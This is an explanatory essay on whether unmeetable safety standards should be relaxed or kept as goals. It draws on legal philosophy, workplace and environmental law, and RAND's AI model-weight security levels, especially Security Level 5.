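# Should safety standards that nobody can meet be relaxed or kept as aspirations?

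## What it means for a safety standard to be unmeetable

A safety standard sets how safe something must be, such as how much arsenic drinking water may contain, how much a car may pollute, or how well a company must guard a dangerous technology. Most standards are achievable, and disputes over them are usually about cost. A few are unmeetable, meaning that nobody can meet them, or show that they have met them, while continuing the activity they regulate. People who agree that a standard is unmeetable still disagree about whether to relax it to an achievable level or keep it as a goal. This dispute is an old one in health, safety and environmental law. It has recently arisen in artificial intelligence, where companies wrote requirements for future systems before they knew whether they could satisfy them.

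A legislature can write a standard's level into a statute, as the US Congress did in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90 percent within about five years. More often, the legislature states an aim and an agency with technical staff sets the number. Companies also set standards for themselves, alone or through industry bodies. All these standards are binding because a breach ought to bring a consequence, such as a fine, a halt to operations or a withheld permit. A company's own standard binds it only weakly unless a law, a contract or an outside body enforces it, because the managers who wrote the standard can rewrite it.

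American drinking water rules distinguish between limits, goals and recommendations. The Environmental Protection Agency caps arsenic at 10 parts per billion, and a water utility that exceeds the cap breaks the law. The agency also publishes a health goal of zero arsenic, which no utility has to reach, but the law requires the agency to set the cap as close to that goal as is feasible. For iron, which at low levels spoils the taste and color of water, the agency only recommends a ceiling, and utilities may ignore it unless their state requires them to follow it. AI has similar recommendations. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) offers draft security advice from the US standards agency NIST, and private data centers are free to decline it.

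Four terms recur in the AI cases. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its safety framework is a published policy on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. A developer might write one to show that its safeguards at a threshold are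 adequate. The frameworks began as voluntary, but Williams and Freund note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

### Five ways to be out of reach

The complaint that nobody can meet a standard covers five quite different situations, and the sensible response varies with the situation.

Some safety standards are physically impossible to meet. For example, no employer could comply with a rule that workers must receive no ionizing radiation at all, because cosmic rays and the potassium in the human body give everyone a small dose. More money or time would not change this, so anyone who defends such a rule has to argue that it shouldn't be read literally.

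Other standards cannot be met yet but may be met later. In 1970 no carmaker had a production-ready system that could deliver the emissions cuts Congress had ordered, though nothing in physics ruled one out. Disagreement over such standards is about how long the missing technology will take and whether the requirement will speed it up. A legislature has to guess when it sets the level, and it can be wrong by a few years or by decades.

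A standard can also be possible to meet, but only at a cost that would end the activity. For example, a limit on coal dust might be so low that a mine could comply only by spending more on ventilation than its coal is worth. The owner could still obey the rule by closing the mine. Whether the limit counts as unmeetable depends on how one describes the activity, since the limit would end coal mining but electricity generation could continue with other fuels.

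A company can meet some standards only if its competitors do the same. A frontier developer might be able to bear the cost of holding back a model until its safeguards were ready, so long as its rivals waited too. If they press on, it loses customers and perhaps its place at the frontier. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it recast some of its own commitments as recommendations to the whole industry. Meeting such a standard requires no new invention. A law binding every developer, enforced by a regulator, would bring it within reach.

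Finally, a company may have met a standard and be unable to prove it. Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion, an engineer would need this chance to be at most 0.05 when λ = 10⁻⁹. That requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Regulators therefore accept other evidence, such as analysis of the design and scrutiny of how the manufacturer developed it. A developer who had to show that a model would never help anyone build a weapon would have the same difficulty with testing, without aviation's decades of agreed practice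 to rely on.

### Security Level 5

An AI example shows how these situations can overlap. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they hold its abilities. Training is expensive (reported at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), but a thief with a copy of the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, examines how to prevent such theft. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights, sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and gives benchmark security measures for each group.

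Security Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 2 consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere, and it leaves out the threat from a company's own staff. A Level 3 system can probably thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. A Level 4 system can probably thwart most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, meaning those they can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 concerns the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority.

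Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, Level 4 requires four and Level 5 requires eight. At Level 5 the weights, except those in production use, stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and everyone who enters works under supervision. The developer builds its own software and hardware or buys only from extremely reliable suppliers, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. Security also takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to find a critical fault.

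"Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," RAND researchers wrote in 2024, though they thought it could be achieved later and would probably require help from the national security community. They had left out measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, but several of the measures they kept still had to be developed. They also saw no way to use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Isolating AI models from the internet would conflict with developers' ordinary business, which includes selling access to those models online.

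Compliance can also be hard to prove. RAND defines Levels 3 and 4 by what a system can "likely" thwart, but Level 5 by what someone "could plausibly" claim that it thwarts. The best attackers know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so a company that has seen no theft cannot conclude that none took place. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. At the extremes, some thought the Level 3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A developer could therefore install every measure on the Level 5 list and still not convince a skeptic.

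In the press release for the study, RAND (2024) describes the levels as guidelines and warns against reading them as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. The report also leaves open how much security any given model needs. Level 5 becomes an unmeetable standard only when somebody requires it, for example in a framework that makes it a condition of training past a certain threshold.

The 2024 verdict mostly still holds for a working frontier laboratory. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from the AI companies, published a preliminary standard meant to let developers be ready by 2028 or 2029 to activate Level 5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It puts the weights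 in sealed enclaves and physically caps the rate at which data can leave, so that a thief who gets past every other defense still cannot copy all the weights out quickly. Anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. That could rule out training one model across several sites, which requires constant heavy traffic between them, though the draft suggests moving updates on physical media once a day.

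Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips fall short of Level 5. Some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the security of the host computer's main processor, and the commercial designs do not try to withstand physical attack. New hardware features take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government powers, whether anyone can reliably detect sabotaged training data, or whether long-distance links can resist a state. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expected that on the default path developers would probably automate AI research before they reached Level 5. Automated research is also the main situation for which the draft calls for Level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, proposes that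 the government close the gap faster through a national effort.

The verdict has shifted for one narrower activity, running finished models without developing new ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) says that proven technology is enough to build a Level 5 facility for this purpose today. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connected by devices that let data pass in one direction only. The report says that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the facility unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The researchers' next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim rests on engineering judgment and not yet on a facility that attackers have tried to breach.

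Whether Level 5 is unmeetable therefore depends on the activity. A government running a fixed model in a sealed building may be able to meet it, but a company that trains new models every few months and serves them to millions of customers cannot. Some of the technology the company would need does not exist, and the required isolation would make its current business impossible.

Missing Level 3 is different from missing Level 5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks Level 3 into 262 controls that an organization should be able to put in place within six to twelve months. If that estimate is right, a developer below Level 3 has put off something it could do within a year and cannot claim that the standard is impossible to meet. Even so, developers may not have finished. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the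 speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were completing Level 2 and moving to Level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below Level 3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the account. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* recounts that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets Level 3 and that stronger protection could slow the development of models. The problem is therefore competitive as well as technical, since a developer that accepts the delay alone gives its rivals time to gain on it.

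### What can be done with such a standard

Suppose a law required every frontier developer to meet Level 5 from next January. No developer would comply in time, and the government would have at least seven options.

| Response | What the government would do | Effect on the required level |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity | Order developers to cease training until they comply | Stays, with full force |
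| Enforce and punish | Fine each developer, which may pay and carry on | Stays, at a price |
| Relax | Require Level 3 or Level 4 instead | Falls |
| Postpone | Move the starting date to 2029 | Stays, but takes effect later |
| Grant exemptions | Excuse particular developers or uses | Stays for everyone else |
| Leave unenforced | Keep the law and bring no cases | Stays on paper |
| Restate as a goal | Replace the duty with a stated aim | Stays, with only embarrassment for falling short |

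Relaxing a standard is the only one of the seven responses that lowers the required level for everyone. The other six keep the level and differ in what happens to those who miss it, so a choice between relaxing a standard and keeping it as an aspiration leaves out most of what governments can do. A company that has written its own standard has much the same options, apart from fines. The right response also depends on why the standard can't be met. Postponement makes sense if the technology is on its way, but not if compliance is physically impossible. If a developer could meet a standard only if its rivals did too, fining it for falling short partly punishes it for what its rivals did.

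There are three arguments for relaxing a standard that nobody can meet. First, it is unfair to punish people for something they could not avoid. Second, if everyone is in breach, officials can choose whom to pursue, and may choose for bad reasons. Third, people who get used to ignoring an impossible rule may start to treat achievable ones as formalities.

Defenders of strict standards argue that a demanding requirement gives regulators and safety staff leverage and can push industry to develop the safety measures it lacks. They add that a standard based on the level of danger accurately signals the risk, whereas one based on current practice hides how far that practice falls short. They also object that lowering a standard legitimizes the remaining danger, because a developer can then call a serious risk compliant.

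## Whether a rule nobody can follow is a fair rule

The best-known argument that an unmeetable standard is unfair comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller imagines a king named Rex who tries to give his country a code of laws and fails each time. One version makes it a crime to cough, sneeze or faint in the king's presence, and Rex's subjects respond with a pamphlet complaining that a command nobody can obey unmakes law. Fuller draws eight ways of failing to make law from the story, including keeping rules secret and backdating them. The sixth is demanding conduct beyond the powers of the people who must obey.

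A short argument lies behind this item on the list:

1. Law works by guiding conduct. Lawmakers announce a rule and leave people to act on it.
2. No rule can guide people to do what they cannot do.
3. A law that demands the impossible therefore fails as law.

Fuller thought that only a total failure to meet one of his eight requirements for law ruins a legal system, so a single rule that nobody can follow does not. He also saw no sharp line between the very difficult and the impossible. In his view, a rule that is somewhat too demanding is harsh, but only a patently impossible one contradicts the purpose of having law.

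Judges have been wary of concluding that a law nobody can follow is void. In *Bonham's Case* (1610), the English judge Edward Coke did write that the common law would treat an act of Parliament "impossible to be performed" as void. But *Did Sir Edward Coke mean what he said?* recounts that two centuries later the American jurist James Kent took the old cases to mean only that courts should interpret such a statute reasonably.

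California's Supreme Court took much the same position in 2018. A state law required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp identifying marks on each cartridge case as they fired. A trade association for gun makers sued, arguing that no manufacturer could do this in the way the law required and citing a maxim in the state's civil code that the law never requires impossibilities. The court ruled unanimously that impossibility was no ground for striking the law down, as the magazine Reason (2018) reported. The judges said impossibility can sometimes excuse a person who fails to comply, because the legislature presumably did not mean to punish such people.

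Most legal rules work by guiding conduct, but some do not. Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock must pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was. Some of that damage is unavoidable, but the rule still makes sense because it settles who pays. Fuller accepted strict liability for particular dangerous activities, since a company that knows in advance that it must pay for any damage can decide whether blasting is worth it. He was much less willing to accept it in criminal law, where a conviction also expresses blame.

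In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in one of the company's warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended any harm, but the Court said that the food safety statute does not require the objectively impossible, and that an executive may defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. A penalty for unavoidable failure is therefore easiest to justify when it is a fee rather than a criminal punishment. For example, a government could charge frontier developers a fee for every month they operate below Security Level 5. The fee would not be unfair in Fuller's sense if developers knew about it before they trained their models, but a prison term for the same shortfall would be unfair.

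A rule that demands the impossible may still guide people, because aiming at an unreachable target can bring them closer to it. Fuller gives the example of a good teacher, who often asks pupils for more than he thinks they can give in order to stretch them. When they fall short, he can sincerely congratulate them on what they achieved. Fuller warns that legislators are tempted to see themselves as such teachers, but the officials who enforce their rules cannot respond to failure in the same way. They must either punish people for falling short, which is unjust, or overlook the breach, which weakens respect for the law.

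The example rests on Fuller's distinction between two moralities. The morality of duty sets the minimum that social life requires, and people are blamed for falling below it but get little praise for meeting it. The morality of aspiration concerns excellence, and people are praised for approaching it but not penalized for falling short. Fuller pictures a scale from the most basic obligations to the highest human achievements, with a pointer marking where duty ends and aspiration begins. An impossible target can do good above the pointer. In American arsenic policy, the legal cap sits below the pointer and the health goal of zero sits above it.

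People also need to be able to tell whether they are complying. *Vagueness as Impossibility* reviews the statutes that the US Supreme Court has struck down as too vague over the past century, and finds that most tied a person's conduct either to facts nobody could know or to norms nobody could determine. It therefore treats vagueness as a form of impossibility. A statute that required developers to stop every theft by the most capable states would have the same defect, because no developer could know whether it was complying.

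### Obeying by stopping

Defenders of strict standards reply that a rule about an optional activity is never impossible to follow, because anyone can follow it by giving up the activity. Gun makers could have obeyed the California law by not selling new pistol models. Rex's subjects had no such choice, because sneezing is involuntary.

The reply works when the regulated party is free to stop and the lawmakers understood that it might have to. American pesticide law is an example. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating 2018) describes it as a "safe-level" standard, which tolerates no significant risk, whatever the cost of removing it. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 allows pesticide residue on food only where there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result." If a residue cannot meet that test at any useful dose, growers cannot use the pesticide on that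 crop. Congress chose that outcome openly, so a manufacturer cannot complain that the law requires the impossible. California's legislature did something similar in 1976, when it barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste. No approved method existed, so legislators knew they were voting for a halt of unknown length.

An operator can't always comply with an unreachable standard by stopping the activity, because stopping may be impossible or wrong. A town's water utility can't turn off the taps just because it can't meet an arsenic limit, and a public hospital can't close its emergency room just because it can't meet an infection limit. In these cases, shutting down would do more harm than breaching the limit.

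A safety requirement may also amount to a ban that nobody voted for. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration claimed the power to regulate cigarettes, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The agency's statute allowed a product to stay on the market only if it was safe for its intended use, and the agency had found that cigarettes were deadly. The majority reasoned that the agency would therefore have to ban cigarettes if the statute covered them. Congress had passed several tobacco laws on the assumption that sales would continue, so the majority concluded that it could not have intended a ban. The California pistol law is harder to classify. In 2023 a federal judge found that no new semiautomatic model had joined the state's list of approved pistols since its stamping requirement took effect a decade earlier, and blocked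 the requirement on gun-rights grounds. Legislators had voted for the requirement as a way to trace bullets, though some may have welcomed its effect on new models.

Suppose a law required Level 5 security for every frontier training run. Nobody has to train frontier models, and the danger from stolen weights falls largely on people who have no say in the training. Developers could obey by not training, and a legislature that wanted such a pause could fairly impose one. The law would be a problem if legislators thought they were passing a security rule and learned afterwards that they had shut down an industry. If the law covered existing models, developers would also have to delete those models' weights or seal them off.

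### Unable or unwilling

A company can usually meet a safety standard by stopping the activity it covers, so its complaint is often that it can't afford to stop, particularly while its rivals carry on. Whether that counts as being unable to meet the standard depends on what "can" means in the principle "ought implies can," which holds that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, the philosopher David Estlund (2011) accepts the principle for the sake of argument and proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. By this test, nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, though anyone might do it by luck.

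The test is whether people are unable to follow the rule or merely lack the will. Estlund describes a man called Bill who dumps his household garbage by the side of the road. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, but he pleads that he has no duty to take the garbage to the dump because he is too selfish to bring himself to do it. Estlund thinks the plea is silly, since Bill would succeed if he tried and kept trying, and that it would be no stronger if the whole human race made the same excuse. Southwood, in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, grants that Estlund's attack is forceful but notes how natural the opposite view is. Other critics hold that a demand binds only people who have the motivation needed to meet it.

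Under this test, a frontier developer can fairly clearly hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, even if it says competition prevents this. If its board ordered a delay and stuck to the order, the model would stay unreleased. The company may be unable to delay without losing customers and its place at the frontier, but a safety standard requires only the delay. The result is less clear for individual managers. If shareholders would replace any executive who tried to delay a release, an executive might try, persist and fail, even though the company as a whole could comply.

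A company may be able to meet a standard that is still too demanding. Estlund allows that a duty may lapse when it is unreasonably demanding, and he discusses a theory of justice under which everyone must earn as much as possible for the common good. Under that theory, a composer whose music nobody buys would have to find another job. If that is too much to require, Estlund says, the reason is that composing is worth protecting, not that composers dislike giving it up. A developer would likewise have to show that its position in the market is worth protecting even if that leaves people at risk from its models. The company's own losses cannot settle that because, Keating argues, when some people profit from a risk and others suffer the harm, the rules have to be justifiable to both groups.

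Competition does differ from Bill's case in one way, because a developer loses more by delaying if the others don't, whereas Nina's garbage doesn't make it any harder for Bill to take his own to the dump. A developer that waits alone may also achieve little if a less careful rival takes its place, which is roughly how Anthropic defended the change to its commitments in February 2026. That argument is about consequences and doesn't show that any developer is unable to comply.

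Estlund discusses a puzzle with the same structure. Professor Procrastinate has a duty to accept a book review and write it, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Many philosophers say that he should therefore decline. Estlund takes no side on that, but insists that the professor's duty to accept and write would survive even if he ought to decline, because a duty to do two things together does not entail a duty to do one of them alone. By the same logic, it may be true both that all developers ought to wait and that one developer has no duty to wait by itself. The second claim does not refute the first, and it is a reason for a government to make them all wait.

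### Feasibility in workplace law

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to set limits on toxic substances so that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure, but only "to the extent feasible." The binding limit can therefore fall short of that aim when industry cannot meet it. Keating says the feasibility standard requires reducing risk as far as possible without ending the activity, so it permits some significant risks that a safe-level standard would forbid.

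Courts have explained what "feasible" means. In a 1974 case about asbestos, *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Secretary of Labor may consider economic feasibility, because Congress had not meant to protect workers by putting their employers out of business. It added that a standard can be feasible even if it is expensive and causes some firms to fail. In 1981, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, the Supreme Court refused to overturn a limit on cotton dust. The textile industry had argued that the government should have weighed the limit's costs against its benefits. The majority held that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection could be achieved.

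The limit also need not be one that firms can meet today. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about airborne lead, the appeals court in Washington asked whether there was a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could develop and install controls to meet the limit in most of its operations. This test allows rules that require more than current practice achieves, such as the workplace limit on vinyl chloride. Banning only unachievable limits protects firms far less than banning any limit the industry finds costly.

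A limit that is feasible for an industry may still be infeasible at a particular site. An employer cited for breaking a standard can escape the citation through the infeasibility defense, by proving that the required measure was infeasible in the circumstances. Employers once had to show that compliance was impossible, but the commission that hears such cases held in *Dun-Par Engineered Form Co.* (1986) that proof of infeasibility was enough. Under its ruling in *Seibel Modern Manufacturing & Welding* (1991), the employer must also show that it protected its workers in some other way, or that no feasible alternative existed. The defense excuses only the part of the duty that the employer could not perform.

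British law limits the safety duty itself to what is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued after her husband, a miner, died when the side of an underground road gave way. The Coal Mines Act of 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to a case summary by CASCAIDr (2017), a British legal advice charity, this duty was absolute unless the owner could prove that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable". The Board pointed to the expense of propping up every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal found for the widow because the Board had not proved its case for the road where her husband died.

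Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible." The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. He escapes liability only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. When Members of Parliament debated mine safety five years later, one said that the judgments his legal friends had shown him seemed to treat the phrase as the proper and fair way to describe the owner's responsibility (Hansard, June 30, 1954).

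The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" now qualify most of the general duties in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which also leaves the burden of proof with the employer. The European Commission later sued the United Kingdom over the phrase, arguing that European law made employers responsible for all harm to their workers except in narrow, exceptional circumstances. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007.

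These doctrines would treat the AI security levels differently. An American court applying the lead test would probably find a Level 3 rule feasible, given RAND's estimate that an organization could put the controls in place within a year. A Level 5 rule for companies that train and sell models would probably fail the test today, though the outcome might depend on how much weight the court gave to the SL5 Task Force's hope of having developers ready by 2028 or 2029. Under the British approach, a court would not have to decide whether Level 5 as a whole was possible. A developer would have to justify each missing measure separately, and pointing out that its rivals also lacked the measure would help little unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.

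### Whether the goal should fall too

Both legal systems let people off when they could not have complied, without deciding that the danger was acceptable. Estlund defends the same separation in moral terms. He imagines someone who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon but is too afraid of heights to do it. Her fear may well excuse her and so reduce her blame, but she was still required to cross. Someone who cared about the people on the other side would still see a reason to reach them, and would presumably look for another way across.

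The fairness objection is stronger when a standard is literally impossible to meet, at least for anyone who accepts that ought implies can. If no employer can reduce workers' radiation dose to zero, no employer has a duty to do so, and a statute that says otherwise is wrong. Lawmakers should replace that duty with one employers can fulfill, such as keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. Employers can still work toward zero. Few AI safety standards are impossible in this sense. Most are out of reach for now or cost more than a company is willing to pay, and the fairness argument gives no reason to think those standards are set at the wrong level.

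If people won't comply with a standard, that may be a reason to change what the law demands this year. Estlund distinguishes principles, which describe what people ought to build and comply with, from proposals to set up a particular institution now. He argues that a principle can be correct even if people won't comply with it, but that a proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. Similarly, lawmakers can believe that frontier models need Level 5 security and also think it would be a mistake to enact that requirement next January, because it would produce only breaches and excuses. They might require Level 3 now and set a date for each further step, which would relax the binding requirement without conceding that Level 3 is enough.

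Fuller saw a danger in turning the whole standard into an aspiration. He wrote that when duties are treated as aspirations, people start to weigh them against their own ambitions. His example is a poet who throws his wife into the river because he expects to write better poetry without her. Similarly, a developer for which securing its model weights is only a goal can balance that goal against its next product launch. Fairness does not require giving the developer that freedom, because even if it cannot reach Level 5, it can still have a binding duty to do everything it can short of that.

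## Strict rules that regulators do not enforce

Even a fair rule protects nobody if officials do not apply it. For people living near the danger, that is a more immediate complaint than Fuller's worry that officials who overlook breaches weaken respect for the law. If officials are reluctant to apply a strict rule but would readily apply a milder one, the milder rule may leave those people safer. This argument is about results, so it can hold even where the strict rule is fair on the grounds that companies could obey it by closing.

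Officials can fail to apply a strict rule by putting off writing the limits it requires. Once limits exist, they can also pursue only some violators, which lawyers call selective enforcement. Residents near one factory then get protection that residents near another do not, for reasons that may have little to do with the danger.

### How a milder rule could protect more

In a 1978 article, the American law professors James Henderson and Richard Pearson examined the limits of "aspirational commands" in federal environmental law, which are legally binding but set goals that may be out of reach. Giovinazzo (2006), who supports such laws in *Defending Overstatement*, summarizes the complaint that the goals may be worthy but Congress was never sure how, or even whether, anyone could meet them. A judge can easily check whether an agency published a rule by a certain date, but it is much harder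 to make an agency clean the air when nobody knows which steps would do it.

Three years later Mendeloff, in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, argued that American agencies regulated toxic substances too strictly and, partly as a result, regulated too few of them. Strict limits take longer to write because the agency needs more evidence to defend them in court. Officials who expect any rule to be excessively strict may also prefer no rule. Mendeloff compared an agency that issues one standard a year, cutting exposure to a substance by 95 percent, with one that issues five, each cutting exposure to a different substance by 50 percent. If each substance killed 100 people a year and deaths fell in proportion to exposure, the first agency's standard would prevent 95 deaths a year and the second agency's five would prevent 250.

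The five milder standards would probably also cost less per death prevented, since the last reductions in exposure tend to be the most expensive. Mendeloff cited estimates that workplace limits on arsenic and benzene cost around $20 million per cancer death prevented, while the asbestos limit cost less than $200,000. He admitted that the evidence for his claim about lost health benefits was much weaker than the logic behind it, because nobody had roughly estimated the costs and benefits for the substances that agencies had left alone.

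John Dwyer, another American law professor, added a political explanation in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). In his view, legislators who vote to require perfectly safe air get the credit and leave the hard choices to the agency. He thought the worst result was polarization. Environmental groups treat the promise as a right and refuse to bargain it away, while companies fear the law will be read literally and fight the agency at every step. Both reactions make it harder to agree on a workable rule.

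A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows how a milder rule can win. Suppose a firm complies when the cost of compliance is at most the chance of enforcement times the penalty:

cost ≤ chance of enforcement × penalty

Suppose a firm faces a penalty of 20 for breaking a rule. If the rule costs 10 to follow and officials enforce it 80 percent of the time, the firm expects to lose 16 by disobeying, so it obeys. If a stricter rule costs 40 to follow and officials enforce it 10 percent of the time, the firm expects to lose only 2 by disobeying, so it ignores the rule.

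In the second case, the penalty is part of the problem, because even if officials enforced the stricter rule every time, the firm would rather pay 20 than spend 40. To isolate the effect of enforcement, suppose the stricter rule costs only 15 to meet. If officials enforce it 80 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 16, so the firm still obeys and the public gets more protection than under the milder rule. If officials respond to the extra strictness by enforcing the rule only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 10, the firm stops obeying, and the public is worse off than under the milder rule.

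The disputed premise is that stricter rules are enforced less. They may be, because strict rules provoke more lawsuits and officials hesitate to impose sanctions that would close a factory. A regulator told to enforce Security Level 5 on every frontier developer next January would mostly have to order closures, and might order none. But strictness can also make enforcement easier, because an inspector enforcing a total ban only has to find the substance, while one enforcing a limit has to measure it. Two American laws, on air pollution and food, show which effect was stronger in practice.

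### Hazardous air pollutants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 treated the most dangerous air pollutants separately from common ones such as soot. Under section 112, the Environmental Protection Agency had to list pollutants that could cause death or serious illness. Once it listed one, it had 180 days to propose emission limits and, in most cases, another 180 days to make them final. Each limit had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health."

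According to Thompson's *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*, Congress borrowed the idea of a margin from engineering. An engineer who knows roughly what load would break a bridge can design it to carry several times the expected traffic. In the 1970s, the EPA held that a carcinogen may have no harmless dose, so there was no known safe dose from which to measure a margin. Read literally, the law seemed to require zero emissions of every airborne carcinogen, which would have closed whole industries.

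The Senate's version of the bill banned emissions of listed pollutants unless the agency could show that an exception was harmless, and the committee expected the list to be short. Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, recounts that the final bill dropped the explicit ban but did not authorize the agency to consider cost or technology. Scientists later came to suspect dozens of industrial chemicals of causing cancer, so a provision written for a few poisons now applied to much of the chemical industry.

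Once the agency listed a pollutant, it could not easily escape its duties, because it could remove the pollutant only by showing that it was "clearly" not hazardous. But the agency could choose whether to list a pollutant, and it became very cautious about doing so. Staff wrote a full health assessment of each candidate, which took one to two years and cost up to $320,000, then waited months for a panel of outside scientists to approve it. The agency chose 37 priority candidates in 1977. By June 1983 it had begun assessing 19 of them, and the panel had given written approval to two assessments. Graham counted eight listed pollutants by 1985, five of which had final limits. By 1990, seven had limits.

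The limits that the agency did issue were milder than the law's text required. It admitted that it knew of no safe level of asbestos, but rejected a ban because of the economic consequences and the difficulty of enforcing it. Instead, it restricted visible emissions and certain work practices. For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic pipes and known to cause liver cancer, it required the best available technology. Mendeloff cites the environmental lawyer David Doniger, who found that the agency put off acting on vinyl chloride for almost three years because it wanted neither to flout the law nor to close the industries involved. This is some of the best direct evidence that strictness causes delay, since it concerns the officials' own reasons.

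Environmental groups then sued over the vinyl chloride limit, and in 1977 the agency settled by agreeing to tighten it and to accept zero emissions as a goal. It proposed new limits that year but never finalized them, and withdrew them in 1985. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the withdrawal in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v US Environmental Protection Agency*. Two of the three appeals judges initially accepted the agency's reliance on cost and technology. The third dissented, arguing that Congress wanted the limits to be based on public health alone.

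The full appeals court reheard the case in 1987 and took a position between the two. Judge Robert Bork wrote for the court that the agency first had to decide what level of emissions was safe, without considering cost. "Safe" did not have to mean free of risk, he wrote, since people accept some risk in everyday activities such as driving. The agency could then consider cost and technology in deciding how much further to cut emissions to provide the ample margin. The ruling made the duty possible to meet, though still difficult, without any change in the statute. In 1989 the agency applied the new method to benzene. It generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person as the upper limit of acceptable risk, and then sought to bring as many people as possible below one in a million.

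*The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* reported in 1986 that environmentalists were willing to accept limits based on the best available technology if the agency would list many more pollutants. Their willingness, like their decision not to sue over the asbestos rule, counts against Dwyer's account of groups that would not compromise. Congress adopted a similar bargain when it rewrote section 112 in 1990. The new law named 189 pollutants itself, so the agency no longer had to justify each listing. For most large existing factories, the limits had to match at least the average performance of the cleanest 12 percent of similar plants. New factories had to match the best. Some plants had already reached these levels, so the limits were achievable, though still demanding for a typical plant.

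The requirement for an ample margin of safety remained as a second stage. About eight years after setting each technology-based limit, the agency had to check the remaining risk and tighten the limit if necessary. It finished most of the first stage by the mid-2000s, several years late, and issued limits for more than 150 kinds of industrial source. The second stage, which again required judgments about health risk, fell much further behind.

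The EPA estimates that total emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74 percent between 1990 and 2017. Rules for vehicles and fuels account for a large part of that drop, so the new limits do not explain all of it. Companies also had to start publishing their toxic releases in the late 1980s, and some cut them to avoid bad publicity. Nobody measured national emissions well enough in the 1970s and 1980s to show how much faster they fell after the reform.

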